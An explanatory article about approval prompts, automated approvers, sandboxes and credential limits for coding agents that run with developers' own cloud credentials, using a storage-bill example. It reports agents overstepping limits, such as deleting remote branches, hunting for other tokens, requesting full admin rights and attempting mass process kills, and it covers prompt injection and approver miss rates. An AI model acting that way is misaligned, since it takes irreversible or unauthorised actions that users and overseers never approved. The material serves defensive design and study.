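# Consent gates and read-only limits on AI agents that use a developer's own credentials

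## How an agent comes to act with a developer's access

In software development, an AI agent is a language model that calls tools, such as a command line or a cloud interface, in a loop. Developers run agents like Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Kiro on their own computers to write code, deploy it and diagnose failures. Those computers also hold the developers' logins and keys for cloud accounts, databases and internal services. Any program a developer starts can use these credentials, including an agent. Unless somebody sets a limit, the agent can do whatever the developer can do, in production systems as well as test ones.

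A consent gate holds an action until a person, or something acting on their behalf, approves it. The most common kind is the approval prompt, which shows the user a proposed action to approve or reject. A read-only mode lets an agent fetch information but not change anything. Other limits apply to the credential, which is the key, token or login session that proves the requester's identity to a system. How much any of these limits can stop depends on where it applies between the developer's typed request and the system that is finally changed.

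### From a question to a command

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model in an agent emits a structured request that names a tool and gives the arguments, and other software has to carry it out. On a developer's machine that software is the harness, the program around the model that runs its tool calls and can allow, refuse or pause them. The harness adds each result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the model company's servers, but shell commands and file edits run where the harness runs. For an agent on a laptop, they run on the laptop, usually under the developer's own user account.

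Suppose a developer's company keeps its data with Amazon Web Services (AWS). The developer has a role, which is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. This role allows reading, writing and deleting anything in the company's storage, including customer data. Last month's storage bill went up, and the developer asks an agent why. This is an ordinary request, and AWS lists an unexpected cost increase among the problems that developers can give to an agent equipped with its toolkit. The agent can answer without changing anything. It needs to list the storage buckets (the containers for files in Amazon S3, the AWS storage service), check the size and age of their contents, and compare that with the bill.

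The model's first request might be a shell command that lists the buckets. The harness starts the command, perhaps after an approval prompt. The company's storage rejects anonymous requests, so the command needs a credential, and it finds one even though the developer never gave one to the agent.

### Where the credentials lie

Inherited credentials are credentials already on the developer's machine that any program the developer starts, including an agent, can use. AWS documents the order in which its command-line tool looks for them. Options typed with the command override everything else. The tool then checks environment variables, which are named values that the operating system passes to each program it starts. After those, it checks the roles and single sign-on sessions that the developer has configured, and then the credentials and configuration files in a hidden folder of the home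 directory. On a cloud server, it can also fall back on credentials that AWS supplies to the machine. If a developer logs in at nine, a command the agent runs at ten can use that session without anyone taking a further step.

Other tools work similarly. The command line for Kubernetes, a system that manages clusters of servers, reads information about clusters, users and authentication methods from kubeconfig files, according to Kubernetes' *Organizing Cluster Access Using kubeconfig Files*. GitHub's command line saves its login token in the operating system's credential store. If the store is missing or fails, it writes the token to a plain text file, according to GitHub's *gh auth login*.

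Any program running as the user can read credentials stored in plain text. The security vendor StepSecurity includes AI agents with shell access in that group, along with package install scripts and editor extensions. Encryption helps less than one might expect, because an agent does not need to read a token if it can start the program that uses it. Short lifetimes do not help much either. The login command that AWS recommends rotates credentials every 15 minutes during a session of up to 12 hours, so a stolen key soon expires, but an agent working inside the session gets each new one.

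Researchers use the term ambient authority for permissions like these, which an agent gets from its environment rather than from its task. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) treats the leakage of ambient authority as a risk that arises from how people deploy agents, even when no one gives the agent malicious input. One response is to run the agent where it can reach fewer credentials. *Coding Agents in KVM* (2026) presents a tool for running agents inside a virtual machine, because an agent in an ordinary workstation account can reach every file and session open to that account. This reduces the number of credentials within reach, but it doesn't limit what the agent can do with the ones the developer passes in for the job. The survey *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) observes that sandboxes can protect the host machine and still leave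 an agent able to misuse remote services through legitimate credentials. The company's storage is one such service.

An agent that inherits a developer's credentials can do as much harm as the developer's role permits, and those roles tend to be broad. Riggs Goodman III, an architect at AWS, argues on the company's security blog that such roles assume human judgment: a developer holds every storage permission because the developer recognises production data and thinks before deleting it. An agent with the same role can make thousands of calls in seconds, and Goodman says it works without that judgment. That is probably too strong for current models, which often do recognise production data, but his argument doesn't depend on it. A reviewer can read an ordinary program's source, list the calls it makes and grant exactly those permissions, but can't tell from an agent's list of available tools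 which ones the model will choose. Goodman therefore recommends assuming that the agent could use any permission it holds, and limiting its role so that the damage would be tolerable if it did. AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool* makes users responsible for whatever the tool does on their behalf, including any charges.

### Two paths to the same bucket

The agent ran the listing command by the direct path, meaning that it reached the system through a shell command or script instead of through an MCP server. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Many coding agents can use either the direct path or an MCP server.

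On the direct path, the harness starts the AWS command-line tool, which signs the request with the developer's session from the machine and sends it to S3. S3 verifies the signature, checks what the role permits and returns the list, which the harness passes to the model. A few rounds later, the model finds the source of the growth, a bucket full of what look like old backups. If the model then requests a command that deletes them and the harness runs it, the tool signs and sends the request as before. The signature is valid and the role permits deletion, so S3 deletes the files. S3 never received the developer's question, so it cannot detect that the developer asked only for an explanation.

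On the MCP path, the request passes through more software. In the usual set-up for AWS, the harness sends the model's request to a small proxy program on the developer's machine. The proxy signs the request with the credentials of a profile (a named entry in the AWS configuration files) and sends it to an MCP server that AWS hosts. When AWS made this server generally available, it advertised that the server could execute any of more than 15,000 operations with the user's existing credentials. AWS's *Understanding the MCP Server tools* describes one tool that runs whole Python scripts in a sandbox with access to AWS, so a single tool call can contain many operations. The server authenticates the signature, adds a mark showing that the request came through it, and forwards the request to S3. S3 still decides whether to allow the request, and it applies the developer's existing policies, under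 a scheme that AWS adopted to match its command line. If nobody has written a rule about the mark, the deletion goes through on this path too.

A newer route does not use the proxy. The developer signs in through a browser and approves the agent once, and the agent's requests then carry tokens issued for it. AWS states that this approval gives the agent no additional permissions. The approval also removes none, and it covers everything the agent does afterwards rather than a single action.

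The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, *Authorization* (2026), makes authorization optional. It directs servers that run locally and exchange messages with the harness through standard input and output to take their credentials from the environment. Inherited credentials are therefore the intended arrangement for a local MCP server.

The paths differ in which credentials the agent can reach. AWS's *Multi-profile support* describes how a developer can give the proxy several profiles, such as a read-only one for production and one with broader access for development. The agent picks a profile for each call, and the proxy rejects any profile not on its list. A shell command on the same machine does not pass through the proxy, so the list does not restrict it.

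### Why an agent would delete the backups

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Any of them could lead to the deletion.

- Overeager behavior: the agent understands what the user wants and goes further than the user would approve, here by deleting the backups because that would bring the bill down.
- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges how much an action will affect, and takes a shared production bucket for a leftover from testing.
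- Prompt injection: instructions planted in material the agent reads, such as a document it opened while investigating, redirect it.
- Misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own, which the deletion happens to serve.

Anthropic's internal incident log contains several overeager actions, which are steps an agent takes to help with the task but without the user's authorization. One agent, told to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a code base), tried to delete branches on the remote server when the user may have meant only the local ones. Another hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens. An agent can usually reach credentials other than the one the developer means it to use. When Anthropic introduced the feature, it wrote that it did not see misaligned models in practice,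 though it evaluates every model it releases for misalignment.

One of Goodman's AWS examples is close to the storage case: an agent analysing storage costs concludes that production data in frequent use is unused, and deletes it to save money. Goodman also warns that an MCP server could misuse the credentials it holds if someone compromises the server or a component inside it. Anthropic's four causes leave this danger out because the agent need not do anything wrong.

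S3 receives the same validly signed request whatever caused the agent to send it. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* discusses this as the confused deputy problem, in which a program with legitimate authority ends up exercising it for someone who has none. Fixed permissions cannot distinguish what a developer asked for from what malicious content triggered or from what the agent thought would be helpful.

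### Five places for a limit

A limit can be set in written instructions, the harness, the tool server, the credential or the target system. Who can remove the limit matters as much as what it forbids, because a developer in a hurry and the agent itself can each remove limits set in some of these places.

Written instructions are the easiest limit to add. AWS's toolkit includes project-level rules files that tell an agent how to work, and a developer could add a line that forbids deletions in production. The model reads the line, but no software enforces it. Anyone who can edit the project can remove the line, and in many set-ups that includes the agent, because its job is to edit project files.

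The harness can block an action. Anthropic's *How we approach security* describes Claude Code's manual mode, in which a built-in set of read-only commands runs without a prompt, while a command that can modify the system, such as the deletion of the backups, waits for the developer's answer. The developer can loosen these limits at any time. A saved instruction called an allow rule lets the harness run one class of actions without asking. An automated approver loosens the limits more broadly, because a second model decides in the developer's place whether an action may run. One start-up option switches the prompts off altogether. An organisation can impose its own settings and can forbid the automated approver. The agent might also try to change the settings, and Anthropic's default rules for the approver include a block on agents modifying their own permission configuration.

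Both paths start at the harness, but only one goes through a tool server, which can limit an agent by offering no tools that delete anything. The AWS proxy has a read-only switch that, according to AWS's documentation, disables tools that may need write permission, but the developer can remove it from the start-up settings. AWS controls the hosted server's code. For servers from elsewhere, the developer depends on whoever wrote them. Anthropic reviews the connectors in its directory but does not audit any MCP server for security. A tool server's limits don't apply to requests that take the direct path, which is why Goodman suggests removing general-purpose shell tools from agents that don't need them.

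A limit in the credential holds on both paths. If the agent's role lacks permission to delete, S3 rejects the deletion however the request arrives. The developer usually chooses which credential the agent gets, and can choose a wider one later. An administrator decides what each role permits, and can attach a permissions boundary, which limits the most the role can ever permit. The developer's choice of settings does not affect that boundary. Whoever writes the code that requests temporary credentials can add a session policy, which AWS attaches to the credentials when it issues them and which can only reduce what the role permits. A narrow role protects the backups only as long as the agent does not pick up the developer's ordinary session from the same machine.

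The target system can refuse an action whichever of the developer's credentials the agent uses. In AWS, a central team can set maximum permissions for a whole account, or attach rules to the stored data that also apply to callers from outside the organisation. Neither the developer nor the agent can lift such a rule unless the developer's role includes the power to edit it. This can happen in practice because, as Goodman reports, developers often let agents use their administrator credentials. These rules also restrict the developer, who cannot delete old backups if a rule forbids all deletion.

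## Approval prompts and how people answer them

On a developer's machine, the harness controls whether the developer sees a prompt before the agent deletes the old backups. A rule the developer saved weeks ago, or the session's mode, may let the command run without one. If a prompt appears, it protects the backups only if the developer reads it and recognises the danger.

### The order of the checks

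Claude Code compares each request with three kinds of saved rule: deny rules, ask rules (which force a prompt) and allow rules. It checks them in that order and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a developer denies every command that starts with `aws` but allows the one that lists buckets, Claude Code still blocks the listing. A deny rule in any settings file overrides an allow rule in any other, so a developer can't allow a command that the team has denied for its project. An organisation can add its own check through a hook, a script that Claude Code runs at a set point, such as just before the prompt.

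If no rule matches, the harness checks its built-in list of read-only commands, which show, search or count files, or use git only to read. In Manual mode, nearly everything else leads to a prompt. The commands that Anthropic names from the list mostly work on the local machine, and they do not include the AWS command line. The request to list the storage buckets, which changes nothing, therefore produces the same kind of prompt as the request to delete the backups. A developer looking into a bill may approve a series of harmless requests before the harmful one appears in the same kind of prompt.

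When a line holds several commands, the harness splits it and checks each part. The line runs without a prompt only if every part qualifies on its own, but a deny or ask rule takes effect if it matches any part. The harness also prompts when it cannot fully parse a command, and it always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

All these rules for shell commands match the text of a command. A deny rule blocks a command in the form the model usually writes, but Anthropic warns that it is not a security boundary around the program, because the same program can be started in other ways. An operating-system sandbox addresses this by restricting the files and network addresses a command can reach, however the command is worded. Rules are still much firmer than written instructions, and Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, blames much loss of control over agents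 on people confusing the two.

### When four tools prompt

Permission modes mainly change what happens to a request that no rule has settled. Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes six for Claude Code. Manual mode prompts before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Accept-edits mode allows file edits and a few file commands, including deletion, inside the working directory without a prompt. Plan mode normally blocks edits until the user approves a written plan. Auto mode, which relies on the automated approver, is now the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code. A mode for unattended jobs refuses any request that would have needed a prompt. Bypass mode skips nearly all prompts, but deny rules still apply.

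OpenAI's Codex instead relies first on a sandbox, with separate settings for what a command can do (the sandbox mode) and when Codex must stop and ask (the approval policy). According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the agent has no network access by default, and the sandbox typically confines it to the current workspace. Under the on-request policy, Codex works freely inside the sandbox and prompts when it needs to go beyond it. Running a project's local tests would normally need no prompt, but listing the storage buckets would, because it needs the network. A stricter policy prompts for any command outside a trusted set, and another never prompts.

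CoCo, the coding agent from the data-platform company Snowflake, runs database queries and shell commands. Snowflake's *Permission modes* recommends a setting called Default Approvals, which prompts for tool calls that could have side effects. A few tools prompt in every mode, including one that reads the clipboard, which may contain a password. The mode applies to the whole machine, so a developer who turns off prompts for one chat turns them off for every project on that machine.

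Mistral AI's Vibe allows file edits by default and prompts for approval before running shell commands. It also prompts before a tool opens an `.env` file, where developers often keep keys, even if the tool has standing permission, unless the developer has listed that path as allowed. Mistral AI's *Safety, approvals, and permissions* tells users never to run the auto-approve setting on machines that hold SSH keys, cloud credentials or production access. Taken literally, this rules out auto-approve on a large share of developers' laptops.

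| Tool and setting | When it prompts | What a saved approval covers | Setting with the fewest prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual mode | Most edits, network requests, and commands outside the read-only list | Commands that match a text pattern, in one repository | Bypass mode; deny rules still apply |
| Codex, on-request policy | When the agent needs to leave the sandbox | Commands with a given beginning, which then run outside the sandbox | Full access, with neither sandbox nor prompts |
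| CoCo, Default Approvals | Tool calls that could have side effects | One tool on one machine; for database queries, the statement shown | Bypass Approvals; a few tools still prompt |
| Vibe, accept-edits | Shell commands and other sensitive tools | A tool, or shell commands with a listed beginning | Auto-approve, which an administrator can disable |

### What a yes covers

Trusting a folder is often the first approval a developer gives, and it can be the broadest. A project can include its own Claude Code settings, and trusting the folder activates the allow rules in them, so whoever wrote the repository partly decides which commands run without a prompt. The trust dialog lists these rules before the developer accepts. Accepting once covers the whole repository, except for any other repository nested inside it. The project's deny and ask rules apply even without trust because they can only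 add restrictions.

Trusting a project in CoCo enables its instructions, skills, hooks and MCP servers. According to Snowflake's *Security*, most of this configuration reloads silently when its files change, so the original trust can cover a hook that a colleague adds later. Vibe's dialog lists the project's configuration files but does not analyse them. Mistral AI leaves that review to the user and recommends repeating it whenever the configuration changes.

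Adding a tool server means agreeing to run, or at least rely on, someone else's program, often with the developer's credentials. Products differ on whether trusting a folder also approves the servers defined in it. According to Anthropic, an interactive Claude Code session asks for separate approval of the MCP servers that a project defines. In VS Code, they can start without a separate prompt once the user trusts the project, as Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* warns. CoCo asks when the developer adds the server and generally asks again if the server's configuration changes. Hossen (2026) notes in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* that the code editor Cursor used to accept later changes to an approved server entry without a new prompt, until its makers fixed this in 2025.

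Approving a command approves everything it goes on to do. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts before its own file tools read or write outside the project folder, but Anthropic notes that an approved shell command can write anywhere the user's account can. If the command inherits the developer's credentials, it can also access their cloud accounts. For example, a prompt may show only `python cleanup.py` when the script would delete every backup the company has.

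When a developer chooses "don't ask again" for a shell command, Claude Code saves a text pattern to a settings file. The pattern applies to all later sessions in that repository, so it also approves matching commands that nobody had written when the developer made the choice. Claude Code offers this option only when the prompt can display everything the option would allow. Permission to edit files ends with the session.

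In Codex, commands that match a saved allow rule run without a prompt and outside the sandbox. Because one answer removes both protections, developers have good reason to follow OpenAI's advice and check the suggested wording before accepting it. CoCo is stricter with database queries. An approval covers only the statement on the screen, and a different argument or target brings a new prompt. Calls to stored procedures (programs kept inside the database) can prompt again even after the user has chosen "always allow", because the agent can't always tell what a procedure does.

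### Tying an approval to what runs

An approval must be tied to the exact action, target and inputs to mean what the developer thought it meant. CoCo's rule for queries covers the action and any target the statement names. The text of a shell command identifies the target less reliably. For example, a command to delete a database may name the database but not the account, which the AWS tool takes from the developer's environment. The same approved text could then act on a test account and later, if the environment changes, on production.

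Inputs are harder still, because many commands are short and get their real content from other files, which can change after the approval. Hossen measured how often this happens in ordinary development, using 20 public repositories in which one file, usually a deployment workflow, starts a run that also reads other files. Hossen worked out which files each run reads, checked every link by hand, and then examined 5,251 commits (saved changes) in the repositories' histories. Of these, 542 changed at least one file that the run reads. In 296 of those (54.6%), the file that a reviewer would have approved stayed the same.

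The share is uncertain because one repository supplied 130 of the 296 commits, and without it the figure falls to 43.6%. Hossen also chose the repositories because their workflows depend on other files, so the result doesn't describe software projects in general. In projects with such dependencies, though, checking only the approved file misses a large part of the changes that matter, even with no attacker involved. In one demonstration on a copy of a public repository, Hossen edited one line in a configuration file and lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved policy file still passed after the edit.

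An allow rule that matches command text is weaker than that check, because it isn't tied to any file, so it stays in force even after a script is edited. For a single run, the simplest remedy is to execute exactly the commit the reviewer saw. A standing approval can't work this way, since the next commit would cancel it. Hossen proposes recording a digest, a short fingerprint of the contents, for every file the run is configured to read, and asking again when any of those files changes. In the 20 repositories, this would have triggered a new prompt on about one commit in ten.

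The agent is an obvious candidate to supply the list of files. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to do this for four tasks. In 59 of 62 runs, their records covered all the relevant files present. Two of the three failures concerned a deployment with Terraform, a tool that builds cloud infrastructure from text files. Those two records included no Terraform files, yet they were as well formed as the complete ones. Hossen concludes that the agent's list should count only as a suggestion. The harness should calculate the fingerprint and check the list against a more reliable source, such as the deployment tool's report of the files it uses.

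### Rules that approve everything

Interpreters such as Python and Node run any code they are given. An allow rule for any command beginning with `python` therefore approves anything the agent can write in Python, including a script that deletes the backups through AWS, even though the rule looks narrow because it names one program. A developer who saves such a rule to stop repeated prompts about a test script gives up most of the protection that Manual mode offered for shell commands.

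Tools that start another command inside a prepared environment have the same problem. Anthropic recommends that the rule name the inner command too, as in `devbox run npm test`. For ordinary programs, the wildcard belongs after the word that determines what the program does. For example, `git log *` allows looking through the history, while `git *` allows everything git can do. Claude Code's auto mode suspends broad interpreter rules because they would let commands skip the automated approver. The rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

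Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created an allow rule for shell commands by hand, and that the share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% have interpreter rules that allow nearly as much, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they cover all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one without real limits, and the shell prompt in Manual mode is no longer much of a barrier for about half of active users. If they cover only users with a rule, about half of those users wrote one without real limits, which is about a quarter of active users.

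According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode, which skips approval prompts, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% figure combines very different choices, because a saved rule for one test command is harmless. The 25% figure is harder to excuse, unless many of those sessions run in containers or virtual machines, the only places Anthropic recommends using bypass mode.

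### How often people approve

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. The company had earlier reported 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, its account of the automated approver.

A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 97 requests in 100 are fine, a careful reader approves 97, and Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. However, saved rules remove many of the most familiar commands from the count, so the remaining prompts should be somewhat less routine than the agent's requests as a whole, and people still approve nearly all of them.

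Anthropic reports that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans an agent presents for approval, but only 3% of single permission requests. Users might pay more attention when they have something worth reading, but the gap might equally reflect that plans are more open to disagreement than a command to run the tests. Finding out whether people catch dangerous commands would require showing them some.

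### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic tested whether people approve dangerous commands, using 1,053 paid professional testers hired through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so an approval did no damage. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated approver.

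The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the approver blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the approver blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that the approver had allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 commands (143 − 6) and neither blocked 110 (1,053 − 137 − 800 − 6).

| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
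| Approver blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Approver allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. If a command had needed a yes from both the approver and a tester, the pair would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, against 89.0% for the approver alone. The testers stopped 6 of the 116 commands that the approver let through, but they should have stopped about 16 if their catches had been unrelated to the approver's. The commands that the approver missed seem to have been harder for people too. However, six is a small number, and if many testers saw the same few commands, one unusual command could account for the result.

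Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the approver's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, where people answer by habit after many similar prompts, would produce this pattern. But Anthropic does not say that it randomized the position of the planted command, and the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may have been clicking through them quickly from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it explains the smaller part of the failure, because about five in six testers approved the command early in the session, before they had time to tire.

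These results may not carry over exactly to developers at work. The testers were not in their own projects and had no data of their own to lose. A developer who knows that a certain bucket holds the only copy of last year's invoices is more likely to notice its name in a delete command, so the study probably understates how well developers catch dangerous commands. Other features of the design could have the opposite effect. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas a real mistake can look quite reasonable.

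Each session contained one planted command. This was realistic, since dangerous requests are rare, and it kept testers from learning to expect them. But one command per session isn't enough to distinguish testers who approve everything from testers who read most prompts and missed this one. The count covers only dangerous commands, so an approver that blocked every request would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the approver would have stopped in the same sessions.

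Anthropic makes the automated approver, commissioned the comparison and published it in the announcement that made the approver the default. It could choose the commands and the conditions, which is a reason to trust the exact figures less. The size of the gap is still meaningful, because real developers would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the approver's rate. A repetition by an outside group, with developers working in their own repositories, would be more useful than further argument about the design.

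Anthropic has some evidence from real projects, where users had something to lose. It looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and a model graded the harm in each. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action at the level of production damage that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction as the experiment's result, but it may partly reflect who uses which mode, because users chose their own mode and the flagged sessions are not a sample of ordinary work.

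### Fewer questions about larger steps

The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people would review more carefully if the harness asked them less often, and about steps large enough to judge. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan. The user can approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it but still review each edit, or ask the agent to keep planning. For the storage bill, a plan might read "find the bucket that grew, then delete backups older than a year". A developer who only wanted an explanation of the bill would immediately see that the agent also intended to delete backups.

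The 39% figure only partly supports this. A user who rejects a plan may want a different design, and sending a plan back is a normal part of planning. Anthropic's figure therefore shows that people read plans, but not that testers would have noticed one harmful line in a two-page plan. A plan is also less specific than a command. Once the user accepts it, the chosen permission mode governs each action, and an action that departs from the plan may not trigger a prompt.

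PegasusAI Studio is a web platform on which scientists and AI agents build workflows, large computations made up of many jobs, and run them on shared research computers. The agent acts under the user's identity and submits jobs with the user's token. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes which actions need the user's approval by default. The agent can read logs and documentation, and edit files inside the user's workflow and data folders, without asking. It must always ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because a change to its own configuration could loosen its permissions. It must also always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine shell commands.

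When the agent submits a workflow, its work starts to consume shared resources under the user's name. Submissions are rare, and each request for approval is concrete. In one case the agent was repairing a workflow that reconstructs the first image of a black hole, after two runs had failed. With the user's approval, it rebuilt the software images that the jobs needed and resubmitted the workflow. The new run completed 55 jobs. A harness that prompted for each job would have shown the user 55 prompts about things they had no practical way to assess one by one.

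OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar network policy for its own staff, which lets Codex reach expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. The approval request therefore concerns a destination rather than the wording of each command that might connect to it.

For an agent with a developer's cloud credentials, the equivalent of a workflow submission would be the first change to a production account. The agent could list buckets and read their sizes without a prompt. The developer would see a single prompt, just before the deletion, showing the account, the bucket and the files. This approach works only if the harness can reliably distinguish reads from writes in a cloud service, which the built-in lists of safe shell commands were not designed to do.

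Whether people answer approval prompts well remains an open question. Thareja and colleagues did not measure how carefully Studio's users review a submission, and they report that those users have mainly been its own developers and collaborators who already knew the workflow system. For now, they require the user's approval for submissions. Before they let an agent perform a class of actions without approval, they want evidence that it can do so reliably without human correction. To gather that evidence, Studio records what happens after each failed run and asks the user whether the agent's suggestion fixed it. The team had no answers to analyse when it wrote the paper.

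## Automated approval by a second model

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented system in which an automated approver answers approval requests in the developer's place. In Anthropic's study of paid testers, it blocked 89% of the planted commands, but those commands were clearly dangerous. Deleting old backups is harder to judge, because whether it is routine or disastrous depends on whether the developer asked for it. The approver has to assess what the developer authorised as well as what the command does.

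### Which actions reach the approver

Anthropic sorts the agent's actions into three tiers. Tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, run immediately, and so does anything covered by the developer's narrower allow rules. Edits to files inside the project also run immediately, because the developer can review and reverse them through version control. The approver reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to MCP servers and file operations outside the project.

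In the storage example, the approver reviews both the request to list the buckets and the request to delete the backups. The approver normally allows the listing without the developer noticing. Auto mode therefore removes the harmless prompts that come before the harmful one in Manual mode.

Narrow allow rules leave a gap because the approver never reviews commands that match them, whatever the arguments. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends every allow rule for shell commands while auto mode is on, but it adds a short wait to each command.

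### A fast check, then a slower one

The approver ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. It first answers only yes or no, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If the answer is yes, the action runs. Otherwise, the model receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. Most actions pass the first stage, so few need the slower reasoning.

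The second stage can allow an action that the first flagged, but it can't catch one that the first let through. It therefore reduces false alarms but makes the system less safe. Anthropic's first published figures, from March 2026, show the size of this tradeoff.

| Test set | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
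| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Of the 52 overeager actions, the second stage allowed about five that the first had blocked. It also cut false alarms from about one action in 12 to one in 250. That tradeoff is sensible for ordinary coding, but for work on a production database, the first stage alone might be better despite its more frequent false alarms.

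### What the approver reads

The approver receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Anthropic removes the agent's prose because an agent trying to delete the backups might also write that they are plainly obsolete, and the approver may accept the claim. Anthropic also removes the results of tool calls, because planted instructions usually arrive in them and can't redirect the approver if it never receives them.

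Anthropic also tested the approver with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on the overeager actions when it also received the agent's prose and the tool results. When it received only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Unlike the approver, the agent reads tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attempt to redirect the agent. A planted instruction succeeds only if it gets past the probe, the agent follows it, and the approver, which never sees the instruction, allows the resulting action.

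This design leaves the approver with less information than the agent. The agent has seen a listing with the size and date of every file in the bucket, while the approver sees only a delete command and a bucket name. It can't check that the backups are old, or even that the agent took the name from the listing rather than inventing it. When the agent writes a script during the session, the script's text is in a tool call, and Anthropic instructs the approver to judge what the script does. But the approver may see only the name of a script that was already in the project.

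Later versions give the approver some facts that the agent's prose can't influence. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs `git status` itself and shows the approver the result. It also checks whether the destination of a push is public or private. For other facts, Anthropic lets developers write a hook that adds a note to a tool's result for the approver to read. The note could give the age of the files in a bucket, for example.

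### How it reads consent

Auto mode launched with more than twenty block rules, and the current list is much longer. By default, the approver blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, production deployments and database migrations, changes to cloud permissions, and searches for usable credentials. Exceptions include installing packages that the project already declares, and reading keys from an `.env` file and sending them to the service they belong to. The approver therefore blocks certain uses of inherited credentials, not all use of them.

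Anthropic ranks these rules as hard or soft. Hard rules block an action regardless of what the user has said, and the built-in one covers sending private data to outside destinations. Soft rules block an action unless an exception applies or the user has directly described the action. For example, "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of a code base, but "force-push this branch" does.

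Deleting the backups falls under a soft rule, which the developer can override with an explicit instruction. A developer who only asked why the bill went up has not authorised the deletion. Asking "can we fix this?" would not authorise it either, because the approver is instructed to treat that as a question. "Delete the 2023 backups in this bucket" should clear the block, but only for that deletion unless the developer gives standing permission.

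Developers can also forbid actions in conversation. If a developer says "don't touch production", the approver should block matching actions even if the default rules allow them. The approver finds this instruction by rereading the conversation at each check, so the instruction, unlike a deny rule, can be lost if the harness compresses older messages in a long session.

Three cases from Anthropic's log of overeager actions show how the approver should apply these rules. It should block the agent from deleting remote branches after "clean up old branches", because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible. It should also block the agent from searching for other tokens after a login error, because their owner may have issued them for a different task. After a user wrote "cancel my job", the agent searched a computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name,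 which the approver should block because that job could have belonged to someone else.

In each case the agent pursued the user's goal but chose the target or the means itself. Anthropic's approver treats such choices as unauthorised until the user confirms them. The log also records one agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal cluster and another that attempted migrations on a production database. Anthropic uses the log to explain its rules, so these cases don't show how reliably the approver applies those rules.

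By August 2026 Anthropic had also described three agent actions that auto mode had stopped during use by its own staff. In one, an upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, the agent tried to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (groups of containers on a cluster) and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing, as someone investigating a storage bill might well do, and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control of the cloud account.

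Consent is harder to trace when one agent gives work to another. The second agent's session has the first agent's instruction in place of a user's message, so every step can look authorised. The approver therefore reviews the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It reviews the second agent's actions as they happen, and again before the results go back to the first agent.

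### After a refusal

When the approver blocks an action, the agent receives a reason, now usually the name of the rule, and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. A false alarm therefore often leads to one extra attempt instead of ending the session. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops using the approver and prompts the developer. If the developer approves that action, auto mode resumes. Developers can't change these thresholds.

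An unattended run has no user to prompt for approval. In March 2026, Claude Code ended such a run when it reached a threshold. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent now keeps working, but the blocked action still does not run. If the approver returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

### How uncertain the first figures are

The approver let through nine of the 52 overeager actions, a miss rate of 17%. If the 52 were a random sample of such actions, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate (by Wilson's method) would run from about 9% to 30%.

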